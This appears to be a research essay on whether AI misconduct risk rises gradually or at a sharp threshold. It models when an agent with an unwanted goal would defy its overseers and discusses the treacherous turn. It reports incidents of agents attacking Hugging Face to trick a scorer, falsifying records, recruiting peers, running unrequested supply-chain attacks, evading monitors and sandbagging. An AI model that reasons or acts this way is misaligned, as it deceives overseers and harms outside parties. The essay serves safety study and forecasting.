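Suppose an agent has an unwanted goal and an opportunity to advance it by doing something its overseers forbid. Let B be what it gains if it succeeds, C what it loses if people stop it (by retraining it or shutting it down, for example), and p its chance of success. If carrying on with its assigned work counts as zero, the expected value of acting is

pB − (1 − p)C

which is above zero when

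p > C / (B + C)

If the loss from failing is four times the gain from succeeding, the agent misbehaves only when its chance of success exceeds 80 per cent. Of three successive models with chances of 70, 78 and 86 per cent, the first two would never misbehave and the third would do so at every opportunity, although the chance of success rose by eight percentage points each time.

| Loss compared with gain | Chance of success needed |
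|---|---|
| A quarter | 20% |
| Equal | 50% |
| 4 times | 80% |
| 99 times | 99% |

The agent may also expect a better opportunity later. If waiting is worth W to it, the threshold becomes (C + W) / (B + C). With a gain of 1, a loss of 4 and a W of 0.5, the agent acts only when its chance of success reaches 90 per cent. But an agent that expects its developer to replace it soon may lose by waiting. If W is −2, it acts at 40 per cent. News of a planned replacement could therefore change an agent's conduct without any change in the model. Removing a monitor could do the same, because it raises p.

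An agent need not make this calculation explicitly. Training that punishes misconduct only when people notice it could produce habits with much the same effect.

A goal-directedness score would probably give no warning, because an agent that is waiting has good reason to work hard at the goal in its prompt.

### The treacherous turn

The philosopher Nick Bostrom called this kind of change a treacherous turn in *Superintelligence* (2014). In his scenario, an unfriendly AI cooperates while it is weak, because people would otherwise correct it or switch it off, and turns against them only when it is strong enough to win. Good behaviour in a test is then weak evidence of good intentions, since friendly and unfriendly systems would both behave well.

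Bostrom adds that the safety record could keep improving before the turn. Early systems would cause accidents and smarter ones fewer, so people would conclude that more intelligence makes AI safer. They would be right until the systems became smart enough to behave well for strategic reasons.

He also describes a turn that involves no waiting or concealment. An AI that aims to please its sponsor might do good work until it finds a way to stimulate the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain directly. Its conduct then changes because it has found a better way to achieve the same goal.

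In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares distinguish between the time before an AI could defeat humanity and the time after. Engineers can learn from failures only during the first period, but their methods have to work in the second. The book compares this to building a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but can't recover once it is far away.

In the formula, p is low during all the safe tests. They therefore show how an agent behaves when misconduct would probably fail, which may be quite different from how it behaves when misconduct would probably succeed. Testers can stage an opportunity that looks safe to exploit, but this works only if the agent does not recognise the test.

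### Why failed attempts should come first

The change is so abrupt in the simple model because every agent knows its chances exactly. Suppose instead that agents with an 80 per cent threshold misjudge their chances, with normally distributed errors:

| True chance of success | Share that act if the typical error is 10 points | Share that act if it is 2 points |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2% | practically 0 |
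| 70% | 16% | practically 0 |
| 75% | 31% | 0.6% |
| 80% | 50% | 50% |
| 85% | 69% | 99.4% |

With ten-point errors, 1,000 opportunities at a true chance of success of 60 per cent would lead to about 23 attempts. About 9 of these would fail, giving people failures to study well before most agents began to act. With two-point errors, people would probably see no attempts until the true chance reached about 74 per cent.

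Agents that are more goal-directed might give less warning before their conduct changes. If the same training that makes an agent pursue its goals more consistently also makes it judge its chances better, early misconduct would become rarer and the eventual change more abrupt. This is conjecture, since nobody seems to have measured how accurately agents judge their chances of getting away with misconduct.

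Differences in stakes give more warning than errors do. An agent with little to lose may act when it has only a 20 per cent chance of success, and will usually fail. The first failed attempts should come mostly from such agents, including those about to run out of time or pursuing something small.

Christiano makes the best-known case that people will be able to learn from such failures. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), he accepts that people must get alignment right on the first critical try, but expects experiments and failures before then to provide plenty of useful feedback. He worries more that nothing will force developers to solve the problems this feedback reveals before they build more powerful systems.

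His general argument for gradual progress supports this view, since it implies that an AI that can fool its overseers half the time should come before one that can fool them nearly every time. But the earlier AI has less reason to try. Gradual progress in ability ensures that there will be models whose attempts would often fail, but those models may never try.

### When copies act alike, and when training removes early failures

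Developers run thousands of copies of the same model, and the copies may all make the same misjudgement. If 1,000 copies have a true chance of 60 per cent and make independent ten-point errors, about 23 will act. If they all share one error, there is a 98 per cent chance that none will act and a 2 per cent chance that all will. The average number of attempts is the same, but when the error is shared, people usually get no early warning. Real copies fall between these two cases because they have the same weights but different prompts and histories.

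If an attack is more likely to succeed when more copies of an agent join in, each copy may also hold back until it sees others begin. Christiano, though a leading gradualist, described a similarly sudden change in *What failure looks like* (2019). In that scenario, AI systems that seek influence behave well until society could no longer recover if many of them failed together. A local shock then causes some of them to fail, and the failures spread.

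Early failures also help only if developers draw the right lesson from them. Suppose half of all agents misbehave when they have at least a 20 per cent chance of success, and the other half wait for an 80 per cent chance. If the true chance is 50 per cent, the first half act, many of them fail, and the developer trains the model to stop. This training may remove the unwanted goal, which ends the danger, or it may only make the agents more careful, so that they all wait for an 80 per cent chance. Misconduct falls to zero in both cases, so the developer cannot tell from its rate which has happened.

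### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cyber-security test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with a researcher from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, estimates that about 1,200 agents were communicating with each other, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. About 700 of them took part in the attack.

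Flaws in the test made many of the agents' tasks impossible. METR infers that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it into passing them, and stealing the answers seems to have mattered less. The agents recognised that the attack was out of scope and unethical, but joined because they thought it would help the group's research into cheating and because they were inclined to help their peers. Some also looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions, and whenever they gave a reason, it was to fool the scorer, not people. The investigators had to rely heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts, and they warn that these readers were often unreliable.

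The agents' conduct changed within days. They began exchanging messages on 8 July, and the attack began to spread quickly on 11 July, after one agent had found a weakness and another had confirmed it. Over 90 per cent of the 533 agents that had already been on the message board for at least four hours quickly joined in. At least one refused, according to a passage quoted in a forum discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*. The agents seem to have acted as copies following each other rather than deciding independently.

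Some agents also tried to recruit others for experiments that could ruin the recruit's task. They looked for agents with little budget left, and told at least one that it had no score to lose. In the formula, C was close to zero for these recruits. That fits the prediction that agents with little to lose will act first, although these agents risked a test score and not their survival.

No published goal-directedness score gave warning of the attack. The main model involved was unreleased. OpenAI calls it its "highly-persistent internal model", so the company had evidently noticed its persistence, though perhaps only after the attack. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part in the test, and METR had found in June that Sol exploited faults in tests unusually often. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, found that Sol tried to cheat in 12.6 per cent of the institute's cyber-security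 tests, but published this only after the attack, as Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports.

The agents' earlier conduct was a better warning. METR reports that, according to OpenAI, agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May. Someone who knew this might have expected more cheating, but hardly an attack on another company by hundreds of agents.

A gradualist can reasonably count this incident as one of the early failures they expect before a catastrophe. It was visible, and the agents never found the general method they were seeking to fool the scorer, at least during the period METR examined. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators calls it a major warning shot but adds that it might be the last one.

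### One test on three OpenAI models

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, did much better on a test made after the attack. Finance.ua's *OpenAI представила GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra never went beyond its permitted target, while Sol without its safeguards did so in 48 per cent of cases. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks in which Astra received about half as many flags for serious misconduct as Sol. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* gives the counts as 34 and 73, so serious misconduct was rare for both models.

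AISI found the opposite in a different test, reported in *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026). The models had to complete a cyber-security exercise in an environment simulated entirely by language models, so nothing they did could harm real people. AISI switched off the classifiers that would normally block Astra's attacks to see what the model would attempt without them.

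Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed a supply-chain attack (planting harmful code in software that others use) in 29.2 per cent of runs. Sol did so in 6.3 per cent and the older GPT-5.5 in none. Nobody had asked for these attacks, and the targets were outside the scope of the exercise.

The percentages match 14 attacks in 48 runs for Astra and 3 in 48 for Sol, although 96 runs per model would also fit. With 48 runs per model, the 95 per cent confidence intervals would be about 18 to 43 per cent for Astra and 2 to 17 per cent for Sol. The difference between Astra and Sol would then probably be real, but the difference between Sol and GPT-5.5 could easily be due to chance.

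General ability rose much more steadily. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for Astra in September 2026. That is about 16 points a year, close to the trend of 14 since September 2024. At that rate, the index rises by about 4 points in three months. Someone who followed only the index would not have expected Astra's attack rate to be more than four times Sol's.

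A decision threshold would produce roughly this result, even if it were not sharp. In the model with ten-point errors, a rise in the true chance of success from 65 to 75 per cent would raise the share of agents that act from about 7 to 31 per cent. But there are several reasons to doubt that Astra was waiting for better odds.

AISI counted completed attacks, which require ability as well as willingness, and Astra was much better at hacking than Sol. In December, AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) described a test in which models had to break into a well-defended simulated company network. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it completed, its successor GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12, and Sol never succeeded. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would pass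 the test, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

The network was easier to attack than a real one in some ways. A configuration error gave the models more access than AISI intended, and Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) notes that no security team was there to respond. Still, going from no successes to success in every completed run is a much bigger change than Astra's rise from 30.3 to 42.4 per cent on a broader hacking benchmark, as reported by Finance.ua. A jump in one ability, hidden by a smooth general index, could therefore explain part of the rise in unrequested attacks without any change in how the model decides.

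Astra also often asked for permission before attacking, which an agent trying to avoid its overseers would be unlikely to do. According to Help Net Security, it received an automatic reply to use its best judgement, which it sometimes treated as approval even after noting that the reply was probably automated. Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked. Astra still completed attacks occasionally when AISI made the instructions stricter, so ambiguous instructions explain only part of its conduct. Astra may also have behaved differently because it noticed signs of a simulation, which AISI considers the main limitation of the results.

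The results from AISI and Hugging Face show abrupt changes in measured conduct, but they don't show hidden long-term goals. In both cases, the agents were trying to complete a task people had given them, so this was not a treacherous turn. But they went far beyond what those people had allowed, which is dangerous in itself.

AISI's test and OpenAI's may both be accurate, since they put the models in different situations. Together they illustrate how training away early failures can stop one kind of misconduct and leave another. In AISI's test, Astra attacked more often than Sol and asked permission first, so it would be wrong to infer that OpenAI's training taught Astra to be more careful about when it misbehaves. Help Net Security quotes AISI as saying that past incidents are valuable for designing tests, but that finding failures no earlier model has shown remains an urgent open problem.

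Conduct outside simulations also varies greatly between models. In a separate incident at AISI, agents with internet access took unauthorised action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs of a hacking challenge. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and Sol took the other two. A general capability score would poorly predict which model was more likely to do this.

OpenAI also has evidence about p, the chance of getting away with misconduct. It reports in its system card that Astra was less likely than Sol to put incriminating information in its written reasoning. When testers told Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on tests without being detected, and could sometimes carry out sabotage tasks unnoticed. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra was even better at evading some checks on its reasoning,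 although it behaved much like its predecessor on most alignment tests.

A model with no unwanted goal or one waiting for a better chance could produce these results. The rate of misconduct would not distinguish them until p passed the threshold. Telling a model to evade its monitors, as OpenAI did, can at least show whether p is rising, provided the model tries as hard as it can.

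## What a smooth trend does and does not license

Suppose average goal-directedness scores rose smoothly across a long series of models. This would be only weak evidence that risk is gradual rather than threshold-like. Gradual risk would almost certainly come with a smooth average, but threshold-like risk probably would too, because the dangerous tasks may be only one in a hundred of those tested, or missing from the test altogether.

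Bayes' rule gives the effect on someone's beliefs:

odds after = odds before × P(smooth | gradual) / P(smooth | threshold-like)

Suppose average scores have a 95 per cent chance of rising smoothly if risk is gradual and a 90 per cent chance if risk is threshold-like. Someone who starts with even odds and then sees a smooth trend ends up 51 per cent confident that risk is gradual, so they have learned almost nothing about which kind of risk they face.

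### When the absence of a jump means more

A smooth trend is stronger evidence if a threshold would probably have shown up. Let c be the share of the possible range of average scores that the tested models cover, and d the chance that the tests would reveal a steep rise in risk within it. If a threshold is equally likely to be anywhere in the range, then

P(no jump seen | threshold-like) = 1 − c × d

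Suppose the models cover 80 per cent of the range. If researchers look only at the average, d may be as low as 5 per cent, and the formula gives 96 per cent. If they report the dangerous tasks separately, d may be 90 per cent, and the formula gives 28 per cent. The absence of a jump is then good evidence for gradual risk (assuming that gradual risk never looks like a jump):

| | Before testing | After seeing no jump |
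|---|---|---|
| Risk is gradual | 50% | 78% |
| There is a threshold within the tested range | 40% | 6% |
| There is a threshold beyond it | 10% | 16% |

The tests cannot distinguish gradual risk from a threshold that no model has reached yet, so their results raise the probability of both by the same factor. A threshold just ahead is therefore more likely than it seemed before the tests, although the overall probability of a threshold is much lower.

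The models also need to be close together in capability. If two models are far apart, we would expect a large difference in risk between them whether risk rises gradually or jumps at a threshold. This is one reason the rise in unrequested attacks from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra does not show which is happening. With ten models spread evenly between the two, gradual risk would produce ten or so small rises, while a threshold would produce one or two large ones.

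An agent that behaves well whenever it recognises a test would make d very small, however many models people tested.

### What the average can forecast

A smooth trend supports short-range forecasts of the same average on similar tasks. The curves in *EdgeBench* predicted the second half of a run to within about a point, and Epoch AI's index has stayed close to its trend. A smooth average is also evidence against a sudden jump in a general trait that affects most of the tasks.

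A smooth trend in average goal-directedness scores does not rule out a steep region on any particular task. It also does not show that the next model will be as safe as the last, or that risk is low when an agent combines abilities that researchers have tested only separately.

Even the claim that one model is better than another can be too strong. In *Position*, Oh (2026) applied three checks to the leading models on ten public leaderboards, covering areas from language models to audio and time series. The model with the better average should have a lead that isn't tiny compared with how much the difference varies between tasks, win on more than 60 per cent of tasks, and stay ahead when a fifth of the tasks are removed. In more than half of the comparisons, the winner failed at least one check.

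Failing at least one of three checks is more likely than failing a particular one, so this figure makes the problem look a little worse than it is. But adding tasks did not lower the failure rate, which was about the same whether Oh used seven of a test's 57 subjects or all of them. A newer model with a higher average may therefore be worse than its predecessor on many of the tasks.

### Failures too rare to see

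Tests for serious misconduct often find none. If an agent has a probability p of misconduct in each independent run, the chance of 300 clean runs is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. This is 5 per cent when p is about 1 per cent, so 300 clean runs give a 95 per cent upper bound of about 1 per cent on the misconduct rate. The true rate may be far lower, but the result is compatible with up to about 10,000 cases in a million uses. The bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of clean runs, so researchers would need about 3 million clean runs to lower it to one case per million uses.

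Risk can rise steeply while staying below this limit. An agent that fails once in 100,000 runs will almost certainly pass all 300 runs in a test. If its successor fails once in 1,000 runs, the risk is a hundred times higher, but the successor will still pass all 300 about 74 per cent of the time.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to forecast failures that a test is too small to show. A model that refuses a harmful request once may comply if someone asks it thousands of times, so each request has some probability p of producing the harmful behaviour. The researchers measure this probability even when they see no failures, and convert it to a score:

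ψ = −ln(−ln p)

Extreme-value theory, the statistics of record floods and other extremes, suggests that the highest score should rise linearly with the logarithm of the number of requests. The researchers fit a line to the ten highest scores in a small sample and extend it.

Suppose the probability p is 0.001 per cent for the riskiest of 100 requests and 0.1 per cent for the riskiest of 1,000. Then −ln p falls from 11.5 to 6.9, which is 60 per cent of its earlier value. The method extrapolates the same proportional fall each time the number of requests grows tenfold, so its forecast is 1.6 per cent for the riskiest of 10,000 requests and 8 per cent for the riskiest of 100,000.

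The researchers tried this on Claude models, using requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the risk from the riskiest of 90,000, 86 per cent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure. Across all sample sizes, 72 per cent were that close. The forecasts were too low 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method.

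Most of these results concern the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which is quick to compute. When the researchers sampled whole answers from one model, they correctly predicted in about 75 per cent of cases whether the riskiest request would succeed more than half the time.

They also forecast misaligned choices, such as ones that would give the model more power or keep it from being shut down. They wrote 100,000 system prompts (the standing instructions a developer gives a model) and asked two-option questions under each. Forecasts for the riskiest prompt were off by an average of 5 percentage points overall, and by 14 points in the cases that matter most, where no prompt in the sample had made the model prefer the misaligned option.

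The forecasts covered at most a thousand times as many requests as the sample, and the later requests came from the same source as the earlier ones. More importantly for a threshold, the forecasts extrapolate from few uses of a model to many uses of the same model, and do not predict what its successor will do.

### Measuring rates of one in a billion

Sampling thousands of answers per request is expensive. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, reduce the cost by making an unsafe version of the model. They shift its internal activations so that it produces harmful answers more often, then weight each harmful answer by how likely the original model was to give it:

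weight = probability under the original model / probability under the unsafe version

If the unsafe version is 1,000 times as likely as the version being tested to write a certain harmful answer, that answer counts as a thousandth of a failure. With 500 samples weighted this way, the researchers could estimate failure rates of about one in 10,000. At that rate, 500 ordinary samples would contain no failures about 95 per cent of the time.

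One study tested five open models on 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6 per cent of them when it answered each once, choosing its most likely words. With 10,000 random samples per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74 per cent. Harmless-looking changes in wording also made a large difference. Phi-4's estimated chance of giving a harmful answer to one request about spreading xenophobia was less than one in a million, but 19 per cent for the riskiest of 25 rewordings. Running a single prompt 300 times without a harmful answer is therefore much weaker evidence of safety than running 300 different prompts without one.

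The method requires access to the model's weights and a reliable way to recognise harm. The researchers used it only on single answers from models that do not reason at length before answering, so how well it works on agents is still unknown.

It also needs examples of the harmful behaviour to build the unsafe version, and these are hard to get when the behaviour is very rare. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, avoid this by training the model's weights towards the rare event, using a signal that shows when it is getting closer. They estimated the rates of events as rare as one in a billion. For events rarer than one in 10 million, 128 samples taken after training usually gave an estimate within a factor of about 16 of the true rate. That is a wide margin, but 128 ordinary samples would almost never include such an event. The models had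 only about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters, and the method was tested on events whose true rates the researchers could check, such as whether certain tokens appear.

If these methods work on large agents, researchers could track a kind of misconduct from one model to the next while it is still far too rare to show up in ordinary tests. Misconduct that seems to appear suddenly might have become ten times as common with each model.

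### Forecasting a new model's conduct

Before releasing a new model, OpenAI has tried to predict how often it will misbehave. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real conversations with an older model, removed the last reply from each and had the new model write a replacement. Another model then checked the replacements for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After the release, the researchers compared the predicted rates with the real ones. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series.

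For types of forbidden content whose rate changed by at least half, the simulation correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall 92 per cent of the time. OpenAI's usual test, made up of prompts that had caused trouble before, did so 54 per cent of the time. The simulation was also harder to recognise as a test. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts, it labelled at least 98.9 per cent of those from ordinary tests as tests, compared with about 5 per cent of real conversations. The share for simulated conversations was much closer to 5 per cent.

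On average, the simulation did not beat a forecaster who assumed that every rate would stay the same, so the data did not support the researchers' preregistered hypothesis that it would (p = 0.66). The no-change forecast was hard to beat because many rates hardly changed between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. But the simulation was closer on eight of the 11 rates that changed by at least half. Someone who extends a smooth trend can therefore be accurate on average and still miss the changes that matter.

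The largest error was in predicting "calculator hacking", where a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4, but the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They attribute most of this error to differences between the simulation and the real system, which they may be able to fix.

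Other limits are harder to remove. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has about a 10 per cent chance of appearing in a simulation of 1 million. The researchers also warn against treating their results as evidence that the method would still work after a sudden change in a model's abilities, such as access to new tools. Such a change might well bring a threshold in risk.

### What to report besides the average

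Researchers can publish several kinds of result that would reveal what an average hides:

| Report | What it could reveal | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| A curve for each task | A jump on one task among many | Tasks outside the test |
| The worst case | One prompt with a high rate of misconduct | Prompts outside the sample |
| Success on long tasks | Small gains per step that compound | A threshold on still longer tasks |
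| Joint tests of several abilities | Danger that needs all of them at once | Combinations nobody tried |
| Repeated runs | Whether failures are consistent or occasional | Failures rarer than about 3 in the number of runs |
| Internal measures | Recognition of a test that the model never mentions | Anything the probe cannot detect |

The obvious place to start is with a curve for each task, because the data was already needed to calculate the average. A jump in a single task can come from chance, so the curves need error bars, and a few in a hundred are likely to look odd anyway.

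Worst-case results are easy to misread when the number of prompts changes. In the forecasting method's example, the highest probability rises from 0.1 to 1.6 per cent when the number of prompts grows from 1,000 to 10,000, although the model is the same. A developer who tests each new model on more prompts than the last could mistake the resulting increase for growing risk.

Long tasks are expensive, and METR's are already too easy to measure the best models precisely. Repeated runs also have limits. *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (2026) argues that a fixed number of runs per task only partly determines how often at least one of a larger number of runs would succeed.

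Joint tests come closest to measuring the danger described in the fourth step of the argument. A useful one would give an agent a goal to pursue for days, put checks in its way and record whether it keeps to the goal, notices the checks and gets past them. Researchers would need to report how often all three happened in the same run, because separate averages don't show whether they happened together.

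### The levels developers have set

Developers already use trigger levels for some dangerous abilities. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has one for stealth and situational awareness. A model reaches it when instrumental reasoning (working out which steps would serve a goal) lets it discover and use details of its situation, and get around basic oversight, so well that the company "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control" without further safeguards. The level grew out of an approach that Google DeepMind (2025) introduced to detect when models develop a basic ability for instrumental reasoning.

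This is a joint threshold for two of the abilities that the argument about hidden risk depends on. Once a model reaches it, Google DeepMind periodically assesses the risk from misalignment, including in the company's internal use, and adds safeguards such as monitoring the model's reasoning if the remaining risk is unacceptable. The model's propensities can affect this assessment, but the threshold itself depends on abilities, so a model able to undermine control would reach it even if it had never shown any tendency to do so.

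*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on that framework, welcomes the new type of level but notes that the company still relies on its own judgement and has little outside accountability.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas of capability that could cause severe harm. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, the company treats several abilities closer to goal-directedness, including autonomous replication and bypassing safeguards, as research topics rather than tracked categories. In May, OpenAI (2026) called the framework the foundation of its approach, but by August the company was rewriting it, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

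OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May to meet legal requirements, has three tiers for loss of control. At the middle tier, a model does complex, sustained work about as well as a human expert and can reliably evade detection, even by people who monitor its reasoning. At the top tier, it outperforms the best experts on most complex projects, works alone for long periods, and is stealthy enough that monitoring cannot reliably rule out evasion. OpenAI describes most of this scheme as exploratory.

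Each of these tiers combines long autonomous work with stealth, which makes sense if the danger requires both. But a model with top-tier stealth that can work alone for only an hour does not clearly belong to any tier, although it might do serious harm in that time.

A safeguard that applies only when two capabilities occur together can be no more reliable than the test for the less studied one, as a dispute over OpenAI's older framework illustrates. Critics said that GPT-5.3-Codex should have had extra safeguards against misalignment because it had reached the "High" level for cyber risk. According to Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026), OpenAI replied that the requirement applied only when this occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, and that the model had not demonstrated such autonomy. The agents that attacked Hugging Face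 in July reportedly worked on their own for days, which would seem to meet the autonomy condition.

None of these levels depends on a goal-directedness score. Anthropic's earlier definition of a capability threshold, quoted near the beginning, was also about what a model can do. Long-range autonomy is the closest to goal-directedness, but it combines persistence with skill. Leaving out goal-directedness scores is reasonable for now, because the existing ones come from stacking blocks and a high score may mean only that a model follows instructions. The case for including a good measure of persistence under oversight in a trigger would be stronger.

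### The case for a safety margin

If risk rises steeply within a narrow range, a developer that waits for clear evidence of danger may get it from a model that is already well past the threshold. The usual remedy is to act at a lower level. How much lower depends on how far models can advance before anyone responds:

margin = rate of progress × (time between tests + time needed to act) + measurement error

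Suppose a capability index rises by 16 points a year, the developer tests every three months, new safeguards take six months to build, and the index is accurate to within 2 points. The index could rise 12 points in the nine months between one test and the completion of safeguards prompted by the next. Adding 2 points for measurement error, the margin should be 14 points, which is most of a year's progress. Faster progress or slower engineering would increase it.

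Google DeepMind applies the same logic in its "alert thresholds", which are meant to show when a model may reach a critical level before the next full assessment. If progress speeds up, it may test more often or move these thresholds. OpenAI adds margins when it decides whether risks are acceptable, and has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it could not rule this out.

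Safety margins delay useful systems, and developers with strict margins may lose business to those without. A policy of acting whenever danger cannot be ruled out also needs some standard of proof, because no finite number of clean runs can rule out a rare failure. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* similarly criticizes the sections on safeguards for not specifying how much assurance the company needs.

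A margin also has to be on the right scale. A fourteen-point margin on a general index gives no protection against an ability that can jump while the index barely moves. The present goal-directedness score leaves hardly any room for a margin, because the best models of 2025 already scored near the top. It would be better to set margins on the specific abilities a dangerous project needs, and to respond when all of them are getting close to the levels it requires.

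### Whether anything could refute the claim

A sceptic could object that the threshold argument is untestable. Its defenders can count a jump in the average as support, but say that a smooth average hides the threshold. If a model passes a safety test, they can say that it recognised the test, and if there is a gradual rise, they can say that the real threshold is still ahead.

The objection is right that no observation of existing models could refute the bare claim that a threshold may exist somewhere. But that claim is not very informative. A more useful version would specify in advance a task, a range of scores and how much success at the task will rise within that range. For example, someone might predict that agents' success at hiding a week-long project from a given set of monitors will go from below 5 per cent to above 50 per cent while their average goal-directedness score rises by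 five points. If researchers test a series of models within that range and success rises by only a few points at a time, the prediction is wrong.

Several other findings would count against the general argument:

- Models with middling success on dangerous tasks turn up regularly, instead of models that nearly always fail followed by models that nearly always succeed.
- A formula based on the average score predicts dangerous conduct in new models that researchers did not use to build it.
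- Joint tests give results close to what people forecast from separate tests of each ability.
- Clumsy attempts to evade oversight appear several generations before competent ones, and training does not simply make them disappear from view.
- Forecasts of misconduct made before release stay accurate through large changes in what agents can do.

The existing evidence is mixed. OLMo 3 came to mention testing more often without one large jump, as a gradualist would expect. But Astra broke into AISI's simulated network in every completed run and Sol in none. The comparison included no model between them, so how steeply the risk rose is unknown.

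Defenders of the argument can move the threshold further ahead each time a prediction fails, but each failure should make them somewhat less confident that a threshold exists. In the example at the start of this section, someone who finds no jump in 80 per cent of the range should lower their probability of a threshold from 50 to 22 per cent. The argument is hardest to test when it assumes an agent that conceals itself perfectly in every test. Even then, researchers can tell models to evade monitoring and measure how well they do it. That ability should improve gradually if the argument is wrong.

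Nobody can check a claim about models that do not exist yet, including the gradualist's expectation that risk will keep rising slowly. A developer therefore has to decide whether to delay before knowing if a threshold lies ahead. In the example, the chance of a threshold is 16 per cent, and whether that justifies a delay depends on how bad the harm would be and how serious the downsides of delaying are.
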